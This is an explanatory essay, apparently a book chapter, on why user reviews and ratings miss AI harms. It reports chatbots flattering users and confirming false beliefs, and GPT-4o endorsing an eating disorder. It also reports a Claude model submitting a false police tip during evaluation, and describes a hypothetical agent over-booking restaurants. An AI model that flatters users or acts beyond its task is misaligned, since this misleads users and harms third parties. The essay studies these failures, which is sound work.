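Asking guests for reviews also changed where they complained. At 151 American hotels that asked for reviews for a week, one-star reviews on the independent site TripAdvisor fell by 48% relative to other hotels over about four months. Guests had apparently complained on the hotel group's own website instead, where the public could still read their reviews. An AI company that encouraged users to complain inside its product might similarly reduce public complaints, but only the company would see the private ones.

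Even the private survey leaves out most guests, because it covered members of a loyalty scheme and only about 2% of those who received an invitation responded.

### Side effects that go unreported

Many AI harms are harder to recognize than a bad hotel stay. They are more like drug side effects, since somebody has to work out the cause. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a review of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The studies compared official reports with the reactions found when hospitals or general practices monitored patients, so the figure includes reactions that nobody traced to the drug as well as those that were traced but not reported.

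In the earlier example, a thousand injured users produced five reports. At the reporting rate for medicines, they would have produced 60. Even that rate may be too high for chatbots, because patients usually have a doctor who knows what they are taking and can recognise a side effect.

People don't reliably report serious harm more often than minor harm. Swedish hospital doctors said severity was the most important factor in deciding whether to report a drug reaction, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*. Yet the same paper cites a study of five Swedish hospitals in which staff reported only 14% of serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a similar gap in Canada, where the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which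 the skin peels away. But it also describes an Australian centre that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so local practice may matter as much as severity.

Very ill patients and the people treating them have more urgent things to do than fill in a form, and severe illness often has several possible causes. Doctors may also see no point in reporting a well-known reaction. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists factors that can affect reporting, including whether the reaction is already known, how new the drug is and media attention. More reports don't necessarily mean more reports of serious harm. In the European Union, the growth in reports seems to come mainly from members of the public reporting non-serious reactions, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

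### How often chatbot users give feedback

Very few people rate an AI's responses, even though it takes only a second. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines feedback from 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations received any rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users give a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Hearts are most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so they overrepresent those uses.

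The design of feedback tools may be part of why some users stay silent. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback tools in 32 generative AI products. Common problems included hard-to-find tools, unclear wording and little attention to what users would gain from responding.

People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives for writing a comment. Of 78 respondents who hadn't used ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third didn't know the features existed. The sample wasn't representative, and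 the respondents were early adopters, so the percentages may be out of date.

The mix of people who give feedback can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that worrying conversations became more common in user feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. They warn that a change in this mix might explain some of the increase.

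A company can't correct for this selection bias using thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts alone. Suppose 10,000 conversations produce 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 80% of the conversations were satisfactory and users rated 1.25% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would also result if only a third were satisfactory and users rated 3% of both kinds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows that the problem has three unknowns (the share of good conversations and the response rate for each kind) but only two observed numbers.

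In one cited example, a chatbot looked 34% satisfactory from its feedback but 83% satisfactory after correction, though the higher figure is itself an estimate from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote. In simulations, estimates that used rough knowledge of how people use the feedback buttons came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth, while the raw feedback was off by 25 to 43 points. These figures measure user satisfaction, so even a perfect correction would show what all users thought of a chatbot's medical advice, but not whether the advice was safe.

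Users who never press a rating button may still complain to the chatbot. Nam and colleagues used software to judge the tone of developers' messages and found praise or frustration, mostly frustration, in about 8% of turns. That is more than 13 times as many turns as received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### The people least likely to report

The people AI products could hurt most may also be the least likely to report it. There is good evidence that several such groups exist, but the claim that they rarely report harm is mostly an inference.

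Some children do write reviews, as the complaints about sexual harassment by Replika showed. No one knows how many stay silent, but the number could be large because a child may not recognise the behaviour as wrong or may be hiding the app from a parent.

People in crisis are easier to count, because researchers can look for them in conversations. Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 with such signs. Few people in acute distress seem likely to report a bad answer, although some might after they recover.

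Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which the chatbot endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". Some users then acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had supported. A person who still holds such a belief sees nothing to complain about and may even be grateful. Conversations with this kind of risk got more thumbs-up than average. Other users told the chatbot they regretted sending personal messages it had written for them. A study of reviews would miss these regrets because users expressed them in the conversations.

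When a user dies, any report has to come from relatives. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, and say they found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone afterwards. These lawsuits are allegations and don't prove that a chatbot caused either death. The cases became public because the parents could connect the death with a product and were able to go to court. Other families may never learn about such conversations because they can't unlock the phone.

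Unhappy users are also more likely to leave. Developers who stopped using Google's coding assistant had been slightly more negative in their messages beforehand (a correlation of 0.15). At Meta, users whose first-day share of thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Some of these people evidently gave feedback before they left, but we can only infer that many others left without giving any. Losing unhappy users could make a product look better, especially on Google Play, which gives more weight to recent ratings, and these come increasingly from the people who stayed.

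### How few reports are enough

Most of these problems matter less when reviews are used for early warning, because a warning needs only a few truthful reports, not the representative sample an opinion poll needs. Drug regulators receive reports of only a small and unrepresentative share of side effects, yet the European test described earlier still picked up more than half of the important ones before regulators did. Reports from different kinds of people also help. *Severity and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a study in which patients reported possible new side effects that health professionals had not.

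How well this works depends on how often victims report harm. Suppose an analyst investigates whenever three reports describe the same fault, and users report independently. If a fault injures 1,000 people and 0.5% of them report it, the analyst can expect five reports and has about an 88% chance of getting at least three. If the victims are mostly children or people in crisis, who might report a tenth as often, the chance falls to about 1.4%. Ten times as many victims would bring it back to 88%. A threshold of a few reports may therefore work for a product as widely used as ChatGPT even when victims rarely report, but a small companion app could harm the same kind of people for years without receiving three reports.

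The harm must also be as unusual and specific as the tenfold overdose in the earlier example for a few reports to be enough. For a common problem such as low mood, the analyst would need to know whether users had it more often than similar people who didn't use the app.

A handful of reports also can't show whether a fix has worked. If complaints about a companion app halve after an update, the update may have made the app safer, or the people it upset may have left. The company could find out by contacting a random sample of users, including those who had stopped using the app, but the hotel survey's 2% response rate suggests most of them wouldn't answer.

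## Harms that users cannot see

A diner might notice a cockroach on the wall, but not that the kitchen has no working thermometer. If reviews reveal only what customers experience, they should help an inspector detect the first problem but not the second. Farronato and Zervas (2024), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, tested this idea on restaurants in New York City.

### Cockroaches and thermometers

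New York's inspectors visit restaurants unannounced at least once a year and check for more than 100 kinds of violation. Farronato and Zervas matched the inspection records from July 2010 to September 2016 with Yelp reviews of the same restaurants. The Seattle studies had tried to predict each restaurant's inspection score, but Farronato and Zervas didn't trust the scores. Suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 13 points, the worst result that still earns an A, so inspectors were probably being generous near the cut-off. Farronato and Zervas instead used the simpler measure of whether the inspector had cited each of the 20 most common violations.

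For each restaurant inspection, the researchers collected the reviews from the previous three months. A program learned which words became more common before each violation, after adjusting for factors such as cuisine and neighbourhood. Without that adjustment, it might have treated "sushi" as a sign of badly chilled food just because sushi restaurants serve a lot of raw fish.

Farronato and Zervas then used a second program to predict violations at restaurants that were not in the first program's training data. They first gave it only the letter grade on the restaurant's door, then added the Yelp rating and review text. To score it, they took pairs of inspections, one with the violation and one without, and counted how often the program rated the one with the violation as riskier. Random guessing would score 50%.

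| Violation | Improvement from adding Yelp (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hot food not kept hot enough | 13 |
| Contaminated or spoiled food | 10 |
| Live cockroaches | 8 |
| Cold food not kept cold enough | 7 |
| No supervisor with a food safety certificate | 7 |
| Signs of mice | 3 |
| Unsuitable surfaces that don't touch food | 2 |
| Poor personal cleanliness among staff | 1 |
| No suitable thermometer | 0 |
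| Improper use of pesticides | 0 |

Most of the table fits the theory. Reviewers wrote "roach" and "filth" more often before inspectors found cockroaches, and "nauseous" and "poison" before inspectors found lukewarm food. Before inspectors found unsuitable surfaces, reviewers mostly complained about rude and incompetent staff.

The missing certificate is an exception, because diners can't see whether a supervisor has one. Perhaps badly run restaurants tend to have both problems that diners can see and problems that they can't. Reviews of an AI app could help in the same way if developers who skip safety tests also release buggy software, but the reviews would be weak evidence. Even for restaurants, the program never ranked more than 68% of pairs correctly.

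Diners responded to hygiene information in reviews. Farronato and Zervas checked daily whether restaurants on the booking site OpenTable had a table for two at dinner time. On average, restaurants were sold out 19% of the time. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points after a poor review with strong signs of bad hygiene. A comparison with other poor reviews suggested that the hygiene information caused about half of the drop. Farronato and Zervas found no detectable effect when a restaurant lost its A grade.

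Restaurants seem to have responded too. Those with recent Yelp reviews, which are easier to find on the site, were 7% less likely to commit the five violations that reviews revealed best. This result is less certain because it depends on a statistical method meant to rule out that well-run restaurants attract more reviews, and a simpler analysis with strict controls found almost no effect. The working-paper version of *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* calls the evidence suggestive. The 7% is also relative to violations that reviews revealed less well, so some restaurants may have just shifted effort from problems that diners are less likely to notice to ones they are more likely to notice.

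Reputation therefore seems to work for faults that customers notice. Farronato and Zervas conclude that reviews can add to government inspections but can't replace them. AI products have no routine inspections to catch the rest, and their users can miss harm for several reasons.

### Wrong answers about voting

Some errors are hard to notice because the user asked the chatbot instead of looking up the answer. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good checked how seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test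 used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

Whether voters discover such a mistake depends on what it leads them to do. A voter sent to the wrong polling place will find out on arrival, but one wrongly told that the registration deadline has passed may stay home and never learn otherwise. Even the voter who finds out might not post an angry review until that evening, too late to help anyone else in that election.

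Medical advice is a credence good for the same reason, but voting rules are much easier to verify. Anyone with a list of official deadlines can check a chatbot's answers in an afternoon, weeks before the election, so a small planned test is far better than waiting for complaints about this kind of error.

### Unequal treatment

Even users who check every fact in a chatbot's answers can't tell from those answers whether it treats other people better. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other language models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating over a car, and compared the advice across different names. It systematically disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and names associated with Black women did worst. The pattern held across 42 prompt templates. These models are now old, so the study is weak evidence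 of the size of the problem today, but it shows why reviews would miss it, since each answer could look reasonable by itself.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for salaries $2,000 lower than it suggests to equally qualified men. Its suggestions to individuals typically vary by $10,000 because people have different jobs and experience. Two friends comparing their answers would learn almost nothing about the gap. Someone would need to compare about 400 women with 400 men to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

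The maker of a chatbot could easily compare its answers to different users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI examined how ChatGPT's answers varied with the user's name. They found no difference in overall quality, and OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. These results are reassuring, although OpenAI was assessing its own product.

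### Hidden uses of data

Ever was a photo storage app. According to a complaint the FTC announced in 2021, its maker, Everalbum, took millions of images of faces from users' photos and used them to develop facial recognition technology, including services it sold to other businesses. The FTC also said that Everalbum kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

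None of this would have affected how well the app stored photos, so even a careful user could have given it five stars for years. NBC News reported on the practice in 2019. Everalbum's settlement with the FTC required it to delete the models it had built with users' photos.

Once people know about a hidden use of data, they might post many angry reviews at once, but those reviews would only repeat what a journalist had already discovered.

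### Harm that takes months

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to a hospital emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

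The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The man might well have been pleased with his answer when he got it, and by the time he was ill, he blamed someone else. His condition was also so unusual that doctors looked for an unusual cause. If the advice had slightly worsened a common problem such as high blood pressure, probably nobody would have asked about a chatbot.

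AI may also weaken its users' skills too gradually for them to notice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But a doctor who overlooks a growth can't notice the mistake at the time, and might sincerely rate the AI highly.

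### When the victim is not the customer

Apps that make fake nude images from photographs of people are a clear example of harm that user ratings can't be expected to reveal. The ratings come from users, who get the pictures they wanted, while the people pictured may not know that the app exists.

Apple and Google both prohibit such apps. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched both companies' app stores for them and tested the ones it found on AI-generated pictures of women. It published the results in January 2026 as *Broken Promises*. *Dangerous by Design*, its follow-up in April, examined where the stores' search results led.

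| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the apps | Store searches and a list from CNBC | Top ten results for each of seven search terms |
| Undressing apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 |
| Undressing apps on the App Store | 47 | 18 |
| Combined downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Combined lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Google removals after the findings | 31 | 7 |
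| Apple removals after the findings | 28 | 15 |

The download figures don't show how many people used the apps to undress someone, because many of the apps were general tools for editing pictures, making videos or swapping faces. The project also counted apps that put women in bikinis or other minimal clothing. But the stores' own search tools made the apps easier to find. About 40% of the apps in the April search results could undress women, and Apple and Google ran advertisements for some of them.

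Age labels were no better as a warning. In April, 31 of the apps were labelled suitable for minors. In January, the video app DreamFace, labelled for ages 9 and up on the App Store and 13 and up on Google Play, turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless.

New Port LLC's App Store page for *DreamFace* shows an average of 4.9 stars from 14,000 ratings. The page is undated, and most of those ratings probably come from people making harmless videos. Even if victims could rate the app, a hundred one-star ratings from women whom users had digitally undressed would lower the average by less than 0.03, and the store would still display 4.9.

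Few victims of fake nudes, however determined, would know which app to complain about. A San Francisco official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that such an image carries no mark linking it to the website that made it.

There may be many such victims. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than a third said they had been victims of undressing tools, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). More than half said they had used one to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. These figures seem surprisingly high and may not represent teenagers in general, but even a tenth as many victims would be a serious problem.

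Dating and chat apps also enable people to hurt each other, but the victims are often users themselves, so they know which app was involved and can review it. *Weapons of Online Harassment* (2025) found reports of stalking, rape and child exploitation in these apps' reviews.

App descriptions don't identify the dangerous products either. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 face-swap apps by trying to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. They found that 70% had no technical safeguard against this, yet none of the 155 described itself as an undressing tool. They left out user reviews because they were looking for clues that a store could use before approving an app, so the study can't rule out that a few reviews mention the hidden use, perhaps approvingly. Searching for such praise might find more of these apps than searching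 for complaints.

Some developers fixed the problem quickly after being told about it. The maker of AI Dress Up, which had more than 10 million downloads, said it released a stricter Android version the same day it replied to the Tech Transparency Project. When the project retested DreamFace for its April report, the app no longer produced nudes, though it would still put a woman in a bikini. These developers could have run the same test themselves, but they had little reason to because their customers were satisfied.

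### Apps in disguise

In November 2026, AppleInsider reported that Apple had removed 19 apps whose developers had hidden sexual deepfake tools behind ordinary features (*Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*). The apps belonged to a network that *Wired* had uncovered.

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes nudify apps that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and editors for pet photos. When someone installed one, it contacted a server that determined whether to show the innocent version or the sexual one. People were more likely to get the sexual version if they arrived through an explicit advertisement on one of Meta's platforms. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had changed the content afterwards.

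The network had more than 400 connected apps and websites, but far fewer apps were available at any one time. On 11 September, researchers at the nonprofit AI Forensics could still find 27 of the apps on Google Play and 21 on the App Store, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026, in Chinese).

Both groups of customers could have written honest reviews without warning anyone. Those who found the app through an ordinary search would have described a pet photo editor, while those who came through the advertisement got what it promised. Official checks failed because Apple's reviewers also saw the innocent version. The developer and blogger Michael Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argues that Apple's review process can't defend against this kind of switch. The investigators succeeded by following the advertisements and taking the software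 apart.

### When nobody is using the product

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

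No customer was involved, so nobody could give a thumbs-down or write a review. The police received the tip, but a false tip from an AI can look just like a prank by a teenager. Only Anthropic was in a good position to connect the tip with Claude.

Ordinary customers could soon face a version of this problem, because they increasingly give AI agents tasks to complete unattended. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table, and it reserves tables at five restaurants so that it can choose later. The customer is happy with the booking, but the other four restaurants are left with empty tables and may not know which company's software to blame.

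### Comparing notes

Users can sometimes discover harms together that none of them could see alone. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how people detect and investigate a product's harmful behaviour through everyday use. They argue that users who don't understand the algorithm can still find problems that professional auditors miss. Millions of users will try things that no auditor would have thought to test.

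In one of the best-known examples, from September 2020, a white university employee posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. Other users then tested the software by posting tall images with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell, who is white, even when they swapped the positions. Twitter said it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none, but admitted that it had more analysis to do.

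Twitter's researchers later confirmed the bias. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) compared how often the software favoured different groups when it had to choose between two people. They found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. By then, Twitter had begun to let users crop their own pictures.

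Public feedback succeeded here, leading to a better product within a year. But the posts that spread made the software look as if it almost always preferred white faces, when the average difference was small. They also focused on race, although the difference between men and women was twice as large. Users are good at showing that something is worth testing properly, which is all a safety signal has to do, but dramatic examples can't replace the test.

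Users who compare their results can also raise false alarms. In 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and other couples reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and announced in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The couples had seen a real difference, but they couldn't see all the financial information behind it. Their complaints were still useful because they prompted the regulator to check for discrimination.

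Users look for different harms depending on who they are. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for harmful behaviour. Participants relied heavily on their own experience of bias, and working in groups helped them make sense of what they found. Some of a product's faults may therefore go unnoticed for longer if its users are mostly alike.

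Organised projects can make comparison more systematic. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 37,380 volunteers to install a browser tool that let them report videos they wished they hadn't watched. They submitted 3,362 reports, and the reporting rate was 60% higher in countries where English isn't a primary language, a difference no single viewer could have noticed. The volunteers weren't typical YouTube users, and people regret videos for many reasons, but the result gave YouTube a specific question to investigate.

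Chatbots are harder to audit this way than Twitter's cropping tool was. With the cropping tool, anyone could post a picture, see the result immediately and invite thousands of strangers to repeat the test. Chatbot conversations are private by default, and the same question can produce a different answer each time, especially if the product draws on earlier chats. Users would have to share many personal conversations before they could tell a pattern from ordinary variation.

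Comparing experiences can help with wrong answers and unequal treatment because the people affected are users and have something to compare. It helps much less when a classmate has used an app to make a fake nude image from a woman's photograph. Even if several victims at the same school found each other, they might still not know which app had made the pictures.

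## When users approve of what harms them

Users sometimes like the most harmful part of a chatbot's answer best. One example is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. User approval had helped cause the problem and made it harder to notice.

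### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. These scores, called rewards, cover several qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also made other changes, including to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats.

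The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company also tried it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

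| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor user feedback and internal data, and by Sunday they can see that something is wrong. Late that night they change the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
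| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did harm both in training, where they rewarded agreeable answers, and in the user test, where they made the resulting model look good. Because the test relied on the same measure, it couldn't reveal that the measure was misleading.

Feedback was much more useful after the release. Users complained that the model had become too flattering, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In its first statement, *Sycophancy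 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but it hasn't explained how much it learned from public complaints and how much from its own data.

The test users probably reacted differently from the public because each was deciding whether they liked an answer to their own question. People on social media can compare answers, pass around the worst ones and invent absurd questions to find faults, as the user who asked for the hunger affirmations did.

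The flattery was also extreme and sudden. If ChatGPT had become a little more agreeable every month for two years, people might never have all noticed at once. Even with such an obvious fault, the response took four days, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How approval shifts a model's behaviour

A small change in the rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 for both (these scores are invented). If quality has weight w in the total and approval has the rest, the totals are:

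**Frank answer: 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.3w**

**Flattering answer: 0.7w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7**

The frank answer wins only if w is more than one third.

| Weight on quality | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| 35% | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| 30% | 0.690 | 0.700 |

A developer might start at 40% and test two improvements separately, each of which takes five percentage points from the weight on quality. The frank answer would still win in both tests, but the flattering answer would win once the developer combined the improvements. OpenAI thinks something like this happened with GPT-4o. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

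Training then repeatedly favours whichever kind of answer scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 could eventually affect most of the model's answers to people with weak business plans. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

Measuring sycophancy separately is a better solution than ignoring approval altogether, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users get tired of, but not with a false belief that makes someone happy for years.

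Approval doesn't always push a model towards worse behaviour when a company combines it with other judgments. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring replies didn't make replies that took over the user's judgment much more or less common. The preference model was therefore probably better than raw approval would have been, but it didn't fix the problem.

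### Thumbs-up for worrying conversations

The same paper contains the best evidence on whether users approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, or leads them to make value judgments that aren't really their own or act against their own values. The researchers couldn't see what people did after the chat, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

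Severe cases, such as Claude confirming a user's story of persecution, were rare. The table combines the frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study with results from a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of those ratings were thumbs-up.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Thumbs-up rate if the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate if it seemed to have happened |
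|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The last column shows that ratings can help when users regret sending a message that Claude had written, because ratings were much lower than average in those cases. They were not much lower than average when users had come to believe something false. In the main sample, signs that users had adopted a false belief were also more than twice as common as signs of regretted actions (0.048% of conversations versus 0.018%).

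The trend over time was just as misleading. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% in November 2025, while conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the same data. Better models probably explain much of the rise in approval, but a manager who looked only at the ratings would have seen a steadily improving product.

These results come from people who chose to give a rating, and this selection bias could create a gap where none exists. Suppose satisfied users in emotional conversations were twice as likely to press thumbs-up as satisfied users elsewhere, perhaps because they felt grateful. If the thumbs-up rate elsewhere were 80%, theirs would be 89%, even if both groups were equally satisfied. The same pattern did appear across different subjects, so kinder ratings from people who ask about relationships than from people who ask about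 code can't be the whole explanation. Still, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can answer that question because researchers decide at random who gets flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

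In one example The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and told the person asking, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got flattering replies felt 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. Telling people the reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't weaken these effects.

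In a preprint covering two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The difference in quality ratings is only about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an individual user might hardly notice it. But training averages many ratings, so the difference could still be enough to tip a model towards flattery.

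The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the participants who became more confident may have been right. If so, the flattering chatbot did them no harm and may have saved them an unnecessary apology. The evidence of harm is stronger in the imagined quarrels, where hundreds of Reddit users had considered the facts and voted, although their votes could also be wrong.

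In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three unlabelled versions of a chatbot: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to go on talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

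The remaining 45.4% preferred one of the other chatbots, so a preference for flattery is common but far from universal. A company that followed the majority would give nearly half its users a chatbot they liked less.

The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. After each one, people with the flattering version reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral version, and found the conversation more helpful. Yet they became less satisfied with their interactions with real people, rating these interactions 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, and their general mood was no worse.

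This effect is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. But reviews would almost certainly miss this kind of harm. Nobody can feel that their friendships are 0.19 points less satisfying than they would have been with a different chatbot. Even someone who noticed that they enjoyed their friends less would be more likely to blame the friends than the chatbot. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had a comparison group.

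### Users who notice the flattery

Many users do object. For Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, the researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. Some people had simply grown tired of being told that every question was brilliant. Others had tested the chatbot in ways that a professional auditor might use:

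- They proposed a business idea they knew was bad, to see whether it would object.
- They asked the same question in different ways and checked whether the answer changed to suit them.
- They gave the same prompt to rival chatbots.
- They pretended to be somebody else.

A few gave useful reports of real harm. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which kept the anxiety going. Another had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then lost all motivation after learning how little the praise meant.

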